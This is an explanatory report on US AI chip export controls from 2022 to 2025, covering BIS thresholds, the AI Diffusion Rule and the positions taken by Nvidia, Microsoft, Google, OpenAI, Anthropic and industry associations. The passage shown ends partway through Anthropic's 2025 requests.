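# What Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia asked of United States AI chip export policy, 2023 to 2025

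## The export rules and the five companies they affected

United States export controls on AI chips are federal rules about which foreign buyers may receive the processors that train and run large AI models. The government introduced them in October 2022 for China alone, widened them a year later, and in January 2025 issued a version that would have covered almost every country. It cited national security throughout. Officials argued that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens, and later that chips sold elsewhere could reach the same users. The controls also affect private companies, most of them American, and those companies told the government what they thought the rules should be.

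This report covers five of the affected companies, which hold different positions in the supply chain. Nvidia designs and sells AI chips. Microsoft rents out computing power through its Azure cloud service and builds its own AI models. Google does the same through Google Cloud and also designs its own AI chips. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, build models mainly on hardware that other companies supply. A single rule could therefore block one company's sales, restrict where another could build data centres, and barely affect a third.

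### How BIS makes and changes a rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology that specifies which destinations require a licence for each entry. An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular shipment to a particular buyer. The exporter applies, and BIS reviews the application together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The regulations set the standard for the review in advance. Under a "presumption of approval", the exporter can expect a licence unless something is wrong with the deal, while under a "presumption of denial", it can expect a refusal unless there is a good reason to approve. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying if the exporter meets the conditions.

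Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, a chip made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment is subject to American export law.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS impose a control without first publishing a proposal and asking for comment, which federal agencies must normally do. BIS issued the chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency reviews public comments. It released the first of these, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. Every provision was in force by 21 October, and comments were due on 12 December.

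A company's comment on such a rule cannot stop it, and at best shapes the next version. BIS answered the comments on the 2022 rule a year later, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* of October 2023, where it counted 43 submissions on 78 topics. Several commenters had asked for consultation beforehand and for more time before new controls took effect. BIS agreed that both were useful in principle, but said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts, which the rule was meant to prevent.

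### The October 2022 limits and the chips that slipped under them

The 2022 rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to most applications. BIS expected about 1,600 extra applications a year. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to Chinese supercomputer projects, and tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that need special permission. The five companies' requests are mostly about the chips.

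BIS defined an "advanced" chip as one that met thresholds for both computing power and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Bandwidth matters because training a large model means splitting the work over thousands of chips.

BIS now measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the calculation is repeated for each length and the highest result is used. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (990 times 16). The 2022 threshold was equivalent to 4,800. TPP has lasted longer than the rules that introduced it. BIS (2026) used a ceiling of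 21,000 TPP in deciding which chips it would consider case by case for export to China.

Because the rule restricted only chips that met both tests, a designer could avoid it by slowing down the interconnect while keeping the computing power. Nvidia legally did this and sold the resulting chips in China. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, BIS came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

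### What changed in October 2023

BIS announced its revision on 17 October 2023. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gave 16 November as the effective date of the chip rule, but the Federal Register's record of the rule (2023) gives 17 November. BIS dropped the interconnect test, so computing power at the old threshold of 4,800 was now enough to bring a data centre chip under control.

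A buyer could also get around the rule by collecting a larger number of weaker chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and training a model on those. In CSET's reading, officials wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 but could not simply do so, because that would also have caught discontinued data centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Instead, they added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Newer manufacturing packs more computing into less silicon, so density is a rough gauge of how modern a chip is.

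For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the tests worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed for a controlled destination |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, or nothing, depending on the destination |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, or nothing, depending on the destination |

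Suppose a data centre chip has a TPP of 2,000. If it uses 300 square millimetres of silicon, its density is 6.7 and it needs a licence. If it uses 500 square millimetres, its density is 4, and an exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping it to China. The government then decides whether the sale needs a licence. If it uses 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5 and these controls do not apply. Nvidia later designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to stay within the new limits.

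The rule was less strict for gaming chips. It covered only the most powerful ones, at 4,800 TPP and above, and exporters had to give notice only when shipping those to China and other embargoed destinations.

The 2022 controls had covered China and Macau. The 2023 revision also extended them to 43 more countries by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Macau and the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It presumed approval for the rest, and said it required those licences to see where chips were going, after reports that buyers had diverted them through third countries.

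BIS also began to require a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. CSET notes that BIS had never before used a customer's headquarters in this way to stop circumvention. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably reject an application to send H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, but would probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company. Exports to a German subsidiary of China's Tencent had not needed a licence before and would now be reviewed case by case.

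A Chinese company that could no longer buy H100s for a data centre abroad could still rent time on them from a cloud provider headquartered outside China, including American providers. Microsoft and Google both sell this service, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). BIS did not restrict it in 2023, but asked the public for comments on the risk.

In October 2024, BIS created a data centre version of its "validated end user" status, which lets operators that pass a security review receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. In December it added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

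### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the last large chip rule of the Biden administration, BIS shifted its focus from small numbers of chips reaching a few dangerous destinations to large numbers of chips going anywhere. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes huge clusters of chips, and that chips and models can leak from any country. Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in places the controls did not cover. But BIS also reasoned that American companies needed to build abroad to stay ahead, and that foreign users stood to gain from AI. It therefore decided to steer the largest clusters towards trusted countries and operators while letting smaller sales proceed. Harithas (2025), in an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the result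 sweeping and interventionist, and contrasted it with a simple line around China and a few other countries. That contrast is somewhat overstated, since the 2023 controls already covered 44 countries and Macau, but the 2025 rule was still more ambitious.

BIS first required a licence to export the most powerful class of chips, those in the first two rows of the table above, anywhere in the world. It then made exceptions that depended on the country, the size of the order and the buyer.

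The rule sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and companies came to call tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. A company located in Tier 1, with its ultimate parent there too, could keep buying chips in any quantity without a licence once it had signed a certificate promising not to pass them to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. Tier 3 was Macau and the embargoed countries, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full. BIS left the existing strict rules for Tier 3 unchanged. Tier 2 was everyone else, including some close American partners such as India, Israel, Poland, Singapore,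 Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

A Tier 2 buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year without a licence. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. BIS added together all purchases under the same ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries.

**The country cap.** Exporters had to apply for a licence for orders above that threshold. BIS would presume approval until the licences it had granted for a country totalled 790 million TPP, and would refuse applications after that. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027. BIS could double it for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips. BIS counted only licensed chips towards the cap, which excluded small orders under the threshold.

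**Validated end users.** The largest buyers had a separate route, which BIS split in two.

Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply for universal status, which would let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 under one authorisation. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their total computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the 7 per cent limit on its own, but under the 25 per cent limit a company that placed 7 per cent in each of three Tier 2 countries would have only 4 per cent left for all the others. Of the five companies, this provision was most relevant to Microsoft and Google. A cloud company owning the equivalent of one million H100s, for example,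 could have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, including up to 70,000 in India, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

National status was open to companies from Tier 2 as well, and covered one country at a time. BIS set a ceiling for each company in each country, which rose every quarter from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep the companies about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the leading developers to need. Chips under either status did not count against the country cap.

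Both kinds of status required an operator to meet the federal government's high-level security standard for cloud services, vet staff with access to the data centre, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, and report its stock of chips to BIS twice a year. An operator with universal status also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips could go to a new data centre.

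**Model weights.** BIS also controlled AI models for the first time, through their weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The control applied to models with private weights that took 10²⁶ or more computing operations to train. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications to send such weights to companies from outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could store them in Tier 2 if the facility met the security conditions. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips.

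BIS did not restrict published, or "open", weights, judging that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being and that no open model was yet known to have passed the 10²⁶ threshold. It also exempted any private model less capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. The rule governed where weights were stored and who held them, but put no new limit on access over the internet, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have kept selling the use of their models to customers in Tier 2.

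A cloud company with validated status could rent out chips for running models, but not for training a controlled model for a customer from outside Tier 1. This partly closed the 2023 gap, though only for the largest training runs.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for comments. Unusually for a chip rule, this let industry comment before it had to comply. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions. BIS never enforced the rule; it told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

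### The limits counted in chips

TPP figures in the hundreds of millions are hard to picture, but dividing them by 15,800 converts them to numbers of H100s, the unit most of the companies and their critics used to discuss the rule.

| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100 chips, about |
|---|---|---|
| No-licence threshold, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
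| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, last quarter of 2025 | 1.5825 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

Perkins Coie and Clifford Chance give the same round chip counts for the country cap and the 2027 ceiling. BIS set the limits in computing power, so a buyer choosing a newer chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would get half as many. Because the country cap stayed the same through the end of 2027, it would have allowed fewer chips with each new generation.

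Take a company with its headquarters in a Tier 2 country, ordering in early 2025 with the rule in force.

If the company wanted 1,000 H100s, the order would total 15.8 million TPP, well under the threshold, so it would need no licence. The exporter would have to notify BIS before shipping, a requirement that started at 3.2 million TPP, or around 200 chips. The company would sign a statement that it had not used up its allowance for the year, and the exporter would send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. The company could buy about 700 more H100s before January.

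An order for 10,000 chips comes to 158 million TPP. Buying them under the threshold of 1,700 chips a year would take six years. The exporter would instead apply for a licence and attach a firm purchase order, and BIS would presume approval if the country still had room under its cap. The order would use a fifth of that cap, so early buyers would have good prospects, but a sixth buyer of the same size would have none unless the government had secured the higher cap. The company could also have sought national validated status, whose initial ceiling of 40,000 chips was well above its order.

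An ordinary licence would not work for an order of 100,000 chips, or 1.58 billion TPP, which is twice the country cap. Even if government assurances doubled the cap, the order would use all of it. The company would need national validated status and would have to install the chips in stages, with 40,000 in place in the first quarter of 2025 and the full number only in the last quarter. It would also need its government's help, though the rule is not quite consistent on this. The guidelines for operators make an arrangement between the two governments a condition of national status, while under the main provision such assurances "may be sought".

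The differences in treatment follow from how much computation the chips can perform. Running at about two-fifths of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 1,000 H100s would need eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which BIS began to control a model's weights. With 10,000 chips, the same training run would take nine to ten months, and with 100,000, about a month.

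The third buyer could also have rented chips. An American cloud company with universal status could have put 100,000 H100s in that country only if it owned the equivalent of more than 1.4 million, because the chips there could make up no more than 7 per cent of its total. The buyer could then have used the rented chips to run any model or to train one below the 10²⁶ threshold, but would have needed BIS's permission to train a larger one.

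## Comments on the October 2023 chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on the October 2023 controls after announcing them, so companies were asking for changes to rules that already applied or soon would. Its docket lists 41 comments, about as many as the 43 on the 2022 rule. According to the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS moved the deadline from 18 December 2023 to 17 January 2024 so that commenters could benefit from its public briefings before writing.

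There is evidence of a comment from only one of the five companies, Microsoft. Weber (2024), in *Microsoft suggests Commerce Dept. adopt mandatory cybersecurity controls for AI chip providers*, reported on 1 February that the company had urged BIS to set cybersecurity requirements for every infrastructure provider that supports AI. Microsoft also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The report's subject and its date, two weeks after the comment deadline, suggest that Microsoft filed the comment in this docket. Searches found no comment under Nvidia's or Google's name, though one may exist. It is not established whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one.

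Companies could also reach BIS through its technical advisory committees, which consist of industry officials, or through trade associations.

### What the trade associations can show about their members

Three associations filed detailed comments. BSA (2023), which represents business software companies, listed 40 members, including Microsoft but none of the other four companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) did not name its members but said they account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry's revenue. Nvidia earns far more than the remaining 1 per cent, so it must be a member if the figure is right. In *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024), SIIA claimed over 400 members, from academic publishers to software companies, but named none. In a filing that April, SIIA (2024) said its members included cloud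 service providers, but that does not tie its views to Microsoft or Google in particular.

Even where membership is clear, an association's comment is weak evidence of what one member wants, because it has to suit companies with different businesses. Most of BSA's members sell software rather than rent out clusters of AI chips. In a long passage of its comment, BSA asks BIS to leave customer-management, personnel and design software alone, which probably mattered more to Salesforce or Workday than to Microsoft's cloud business. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to speed up licences for competitors' comparable products whenever it granted one company a licence. That would help smaller chip designers, but Nvidia, as the market leader, had little reason to want it.

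The Semiconductor Industry Association answered most of BIS's numbered questions but expressly skipped the one about cloud computing, without giving a reason. Its members may have disagreed or had no stake in the issue.

### What the chip industry asked for

The Semiconductor Industry Association's main argument was about revenue. Foreign customers buy more than 80 per cent of American chips by value, and China alone bought 35 per cent in 2022. The association reasoned that this revenue funds the research that keeps American companies ahead, so controls that shrink the market can eventually weaken the lead they are meant to protect. It noted that the Commerce Department had acknowledged in December 2023 that export controls may reduce corporate research budgets.

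It also warned that customers were "designing out" American parts. It said foreign companies that the rules did not cover were choosing other suppliers because they feared delays or could not follow the regulations. As evidence of Chinese substitution, the association cited a market analysis that found Chinese equipment makers had won 47 per cent of the machinery tenders issued by Chinese chip factories between January and August 2023.

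That figure is about chipmaking machines, and the period it covers ended before BIS announced the October 2023 rule, so it is poor evidence of how the rule affected sales of AI chips. China also had a policy of self-sufficiency, so some of the substitution would probably have happened without American controls. The association's other example, Huawei's release of a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, could equally support tighter controls.

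Some of the criticism was about procedure. Mary Thornton, the chip association's vice president for global policy, told a BIS advisory committee in December 2023 that uncertainty about future controls was "at an all-time high", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at 'All Time High,' Chip Industry Official Says* (2023). Thornton wanted BIS to publish new controls as proposals first. In their comments, BSA and the association asked for earlier consultation, as commenters on the 2022 rule had done. BIS had already explained why it would not delay.

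The October 2023 controls required a licence for a data centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density was at least 5.92. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to let exporters ship such chips after giving notice, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. It saw no security reason to treat a small, dense chip more strictly than a larger one with the same computing power. Under its proposal, a company exporting a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 6.7 to China would not have automatically needed a licence. It would have notified BIS and waited for the government to decide whether to require one.

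The density test, however, had a security purpose. It was meant to prevent buyers from assembling large clusters of weaker chips, which cost less to build and run when the chips are dense. The proposal would have partly reopened this way around the controls, although the notice requirement would have kept some government control over the sales.

The association also objected to the notice procedure, saying that having to notify BIS and wait amounted to a new licence requirement. It asked for a single review of each product and customer, followed by annual reports. BIS would then have learned of most shipments only after they had left. The association also wanted a complete exemption for chips sold in shops. This would have helped Nvidia, whose most powerful gaming card was over the threshold, and any other company with a fast consumer chip.

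BIS had asked whether technical features built into a chip could justify exempting it from control. The association predicted that foreign buyers would avoid American chips if they suspected that Washington could monitor them, and doubted that anyone could track the more than one trillion semiconductors shipped each year. The first objection is serious, but the second is not, because AI processors for data centres are a tiny fraction of those shipments and BIS had no reason to track the rest.

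Another dispute was over the word "headquartered". The licensing rule for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies depended on it, and exporters complained that they could not always tell where a buyer's ultimate parent was based. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to consider only the law under which a company was organised, which anyone can look up. SIIA preferred a test of majority ownership, with guidance on holding companies.

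The choice of definition mattered because the parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are both registered in the Cayman Islands. Read literally, the chip association's definition would have exempted their foreign subsidiaries from the headquarters rule, so a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba could have bought H100s on the same terms as any other Saudi company. The association's comment doesn't suggest that it intended this, and its stated concern was that honest exporters should be able to comply. SIIA's majority test would have handled this case better if BIS had traced ownership through the holding company, but it might also have missed Alibaba and Tencent because their shares are widely held.

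All three associations praised BIS for exempting "deemed exports" from the new controls. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which American export law treats as an export to that person's country. BSA said that without the exemption, American companies would have needed a licence for each affected researcher, and that licences for Chinese nationals would mostly have been refused. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to extend the exemption to two neighbouring categories of chip and computer technology, because many of the same engineers still needed licences for those. It complained that BIS sometimes granted these licences on conditions so strict that the employee could not do the job.

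### The chips Nvidia redesigned for China

Nvidia's products and investor filings show its response to the controls most clearly. After the 2022 rule, it sold the A800 and H800 in China in place of the A100 and H100. Export Compliance Daily reported that administration officials expected the new density threshold to cover both chips. Dropping the interconnect test would have been enough to cover them, because both had the full computing power of the originals.

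Nvidia's specifications for the chips closely followed each version of the rule. In 2022, BIS set the interconnect threshold at 600 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP, about | Interconnect, gigabytes a second | Performance density, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800, for China | 5,000 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 |
| H800, for China | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 |
| H20, for China | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 |

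On 17 October 2023, the day BIS announced the new controls, Nvidia said in a securities filing that they covered the first four chips in the table, two other data centre products and its top gaming card, the RTX 4090. It warned that the rule might disrupt product development and force it to move some operations out of the affected countries. But it expected no meaningful effect on its near-term results, because demand elsewhere was strong. A week later Nvidia disclosed that the government had made the licence requirement effective immediately for its most powerful data centre chips, removing the remaining weeks in which it could have shipped them to China without a licence.

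Nvidia's first filing is calmer than the chip association's warnings, but the two are compatible. The association was writing about research budgets and market share over many years, while Nvidia was telling shareholders about the next few quarters, at a time when it could sell almost everything it made. The filing is the more reliable guide to the immediate cost because a company can be held liable for misleading its investors.

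Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024. Its computing power is about a seventh of the H100's, just under the 2,400 TPP at which even a low-density chip required notice. Chips below that threshold required notice only at a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20's is 2.9, so Nvidia could ship it to China without a licence or advance notice. BIS no longer counted interconnect speed, so Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second. The H20 has more memory than the standard H100 and reads it faster. Running a trained model depends heavily on how quickly a chip can fetch the model's weights, so the H20 runs trained models much better than one would expect from its TPP.

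Nvidia did all this legally. The redesigns show that it valued Chinese sales enough to build separate products for China under two successive rules. They are weaker evidence of what Nvidia thought the rules should be, because a company that fully accepted the limits would also have had reason to sell any chips they allowed.

### Whether China could rent what it could not buy

Chinese companies could still legally rent the chips they could not buy. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In 2023 it asked commenters whether that should change.

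CSET (2024) noted that BIS had combined two aims: stopping Chinese organisations from using foreign data centres to get around the chip controls, and watching for anyone, in any country, training a large model with dangerous capabilities on rented chips. The second aim went well beyond export controls on China and was part of the Biden administration's wider AI policy, set out in an October 2023 executive order.

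The cloud industry resisted both, to different degrees. BSA urged BIS to reaffirm its earlier opinions that cloud services are not exports. It accepted that extra controls might be justified for military users and organisations on the Entity List if they were using advanced chips for military purposes, and asked BIS to name those organisations. But BSA strongly opposed a ban covering a whole country. It predicted Chinese customers, and multinational companies operating in China, would move to Chinese cloud providers, and China would develop its own AI chips faster. In the comment that Weber reported, Microsoft took the same position on a blanket ban.

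SIIA mainly argued that providers would have little to report about their customers' models, because customers encrypt their data and usually treat their training methods as trade secrets. It also said that a reporting duty would lose providers business to foreign rivals that did not ask customers for such information. SIIA wanted any such duty to fall on the customer. If BIS did regulate providers, SIIA wanted a complete list of the customers affected and the same obligations for American and foreign companies.

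In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) took a different view of how much cloud providers can see. Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Egan, a student at Harvard's Kennedy School, filed in their own names. They pointed out that cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses for billing. A regulator could therefore require checks on any customer whose use exceeds a set threshold, without anyone opening an encrypted file.

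Heim and Egan suggested starting with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the executive order. That would have exempted nearly every cloud customer, but it would also have missed any Chinese developer training a model no larger than those that existed in 2023, since they chose the threshold to capture only the next generation. To cover some of the computing below the threshold, they proposed that cloud providers report every six months how much computing they were renting to each region.

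Heim and Egan also opposed a blanket ban. They recommended barring organisations on the Entity List from renting above the threshold, and not restricting other Chinese customers until the risks of new models became clearer. They argued that waiting was less dangerous with rented chips because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while exported chips can't be recalled from China.

CSET noted that a developer could evade a computing threshold by dividing a training run among several cloud companies and staying below the limit at each. As a partial remedy, Heim and Egan suggested that providers use a cryptographic method to compare their lists of heavy users, revealing only the names they have in common. A customer using several false identities could still escape detection, so the scheme would depend on how well the companies verified their customers' identities.

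CSET had no cloud business to protect, but it advised BIS not to restrict cloud rentals by Chinese customers. It thought the headquarters rule had already dealt with the greater danger, which was Chinese cloud companies buying controlled chips for their own data centres abroad. It also doubted that many Chinese developers were training advanced models on American clouds, because there was little public evidence of it and Chinese law required security reviews before companies could send some kinds of data abroad. Organisations connected to the Chinese military would not want to use foreign providers, and mostly would not be able to.

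CSET weighed several drawbacks against this small benefit. BIS's existing powers did not directly cover most cloud services. To restrict them, BIS would have had to use its authority over the activities of "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and residents, and anyone in the United States. A foreign provider could avoid the restrictions by keeping Americans out of its sales to China. This made it nearly impossible for BIS to meet SIIA's demand for equal treatment of foreign providers without new powers or help from allies.

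Foreign providers were also gaining the means to compete. CSET gave the example of Yotta, an Indian company that had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order another 16,000 by March 2025. The 2023 controls required no licence for chips going to India. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together held about two-thirds of the market in early 2023, so American companies would have borne most of the cost of an American restriction. Washington could also have required American providers to report on Chinese AI projects, and a ban would have removed that source of information.

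CSET's advice depended on conditions that could change. CSET expected the incentive to rent abroad to grow as American chips improved and the chips available inside China fell behind, so a restriction that was not worthwhile in January 2024 could become worthwhile later.

Microsoft and Google had an obvious commercial reason to want sales to Chinese customers to remain legal. But CSET and two independent researchers also opposed a country-wide ban, so self-interest alone cannot explain Microsoft's opposition. Commercial interest better explains the industry's resistance to checking customers and reporting on them. Heim and Egan wanted providers to do considerably more checking and reporting than SIIA wanted, and CSET thought better customer checks would make any future control more effective.

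### Microsoft and the rule on identifying customers

On 29 January 2024, twelve days after comments closed on the chip controls, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). Companies could object before any of it took effect because it was a proposed rule, the procedure that the chip industry had been asking for.

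Microsoft had already supported the general idea in September 2023, when its president, Brad Smith (2023), testified to a Senate committee in favor of requiring AI developers to "know their customer, their cloud, and their content". The phrase is adapted from the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to check who their customers are.

Microsoft was more critical once there was a detailed rule. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reported that the company's filing of 29 April called for removing "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Microsoft wanted the rule to make providers collect only the information most likely to be useful.

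This position was narrower than Smith's, but it did not reverse his. Smith had endorsed a principle, mainly as a duty of AI developers, while the proposed rule placed specific and possibly expensive duties on cloud companies. Microsoft is both an AI developer and a cloud company, and could sincerely support the principle while trying to reduce its own costs. Its earlier suggestion of cybersecurity requirements for all AI infrastructure providers is also hard to interpret, because they would improve security but burden small competitors more than Microsoft, which already spends heavily on security.

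The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, objected more strongly. It argued that the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process. On this reading, a provider that obeyed the proposed reporting duty would break an existing law. The council also thought customers could easily get around identity checks.

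CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* advised the government to go ahead with the proposed customer identification but postpone the proposed monitoring of AI models until allies had agreed to complementary rules. It also asked BIS to explain more clearly which risks the monitoring was meant to address. Microsoft's request to collect less, but more useful, information was therefore closer to CSET's view than to the council's.

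### What the AI developers said in 2023

In July 2023, before BIS revised its chip controls that October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure the AI supply chain to keep its lead and to keep the technology from bad actors. He defined the supply chain to include chipmaking machines, chips, and the security of models stored on the servers of companies such as Anthropic.

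The testimony came almost three months before the October controls, so it is not evidence that Anthropic supported their particular thresholds or list of countries. It does show that Anthropic was treating access to chips as a security matter well before the disputes of 2025. Anthropic had little to lose from this position, because it sold no chips and controls that slowed Chinese developers would have weakened possible competitors. But Amodei also raised concerns about model security, which implied expensive obligations for Anthropic itself and were unnecessary to a purely commercial argument for export controls.

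OpenAI's best-known request of 2023 came in May, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate that a government agency license the most capable AI models. The licensing requirement would have applied to American developers, including OpenAI, wherever their chips came from. The proposal doesn't show whether OpenAI thought BIS had set the right limits on chip exports, and Google's view of the October 2023 controls is equally unclear.

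## Comments filed on the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its final days, so companies that commented on it in the spring of 2025 were writing to the Trump administration. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the rule and make it stricter, while the Semiconductor Industry Association asked it to rethink the rule. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Nvidia filed their own comments, although Microsoft and Nvidia published objections elsewhere.

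Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, dated 29 April 2025, presented the rule as a continuation of export controls from Trump's first term. BIS had based the rule more directly on the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023, so Anthropic probably chose this framing to make a Biden rule more acceptable to Trump's officials.

### Anthropic's argument for the rule

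Anthropic began by forecasting that "powerful AI" could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Such systems could speed up medical progress and economic growth, but could also help attackers. Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave better advice than earlier models on key steps in acquiring a biological weapon, but still made several critical errors. It expected the first country with powerful AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and therefore argued that export controls would be most useful if they took effect immediately.

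The effect of chip export controls depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. If it were 15 years away, China would have time to develop its own chip industry, and the controls might encourage it to do so. If it were two years away, a temporary shortage of chips could decide which country built it first.

Anthropic next argued that computing power drives capability. It relied on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its size, training data and training computation increase. It cited an estimate that the computation behind notable models grew 350 million-fold in 13 years, while the computing power of individual chips doubled about every two years. Doubling at that rate gives only about a 90-fold increase over 13 years. The remaining factor of nearly four million must have come mainly from using more chips and running them for longer, so the number of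 chips a country can get matters.

Anthropic argued that China was already short of chips and would fall further behind. China could import only chips below a fixed threshold while American chips kept improving, so by 2027 training a model on the older chips could cost ten times as much as on new ones. That figure is plausible for imported chips, since Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is slightly above the threshold of 4,800 TPP, and doubling every two years for seven years gives a factor of 11. But the threshold does not limit the chips China makes, so the argument holds only if those also stay well behind American ones.

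Anthropic also supported the rule's country caps and domestic computing requirements as a way to avoid losing data centres to other countries. It said that AI chips and electrical grid equipment were too scarce for companies to build in the United States and abroad at the same time, so data centres abroad would displace those at home. It added that foreign governments were offering money and energy to attract data centres, and that within three to five years Americans might depend on foreign data centres to run their AI. Anthropic compared this with solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which it said the United States developed and commercialised before China came to dominate both.

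This holds if chips are the bottleneck, because a chip installed in India cannot also run in Texas. It is weaker if the shortage is of power plants or grid connections in the United States, since chips might then sit idle there and a data centre abroad would not displace an American one. The comparison with solar panels is also loose, because a factory that moves abroad takes production and skills with it, while Microsoft would still own and control a data centre it built in Poland. Anthropic, which buys computing power, also stood to gain if fewer foreign buyers competed for scarce chips.

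### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and its compliance date of 15 May, even if officials planned to revise it later. It argued that any pause would let Chinese companies stockpile chips through third countries. It noted that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before the government restricted them in April 2025. Those orders are reasonable evidence that Chinese buyers purchase early when they expect a ban. Anthropic's other stockpiling figures, such as a 46 per cent rise in Chinese imports in 2023, are for chipmaking machines.

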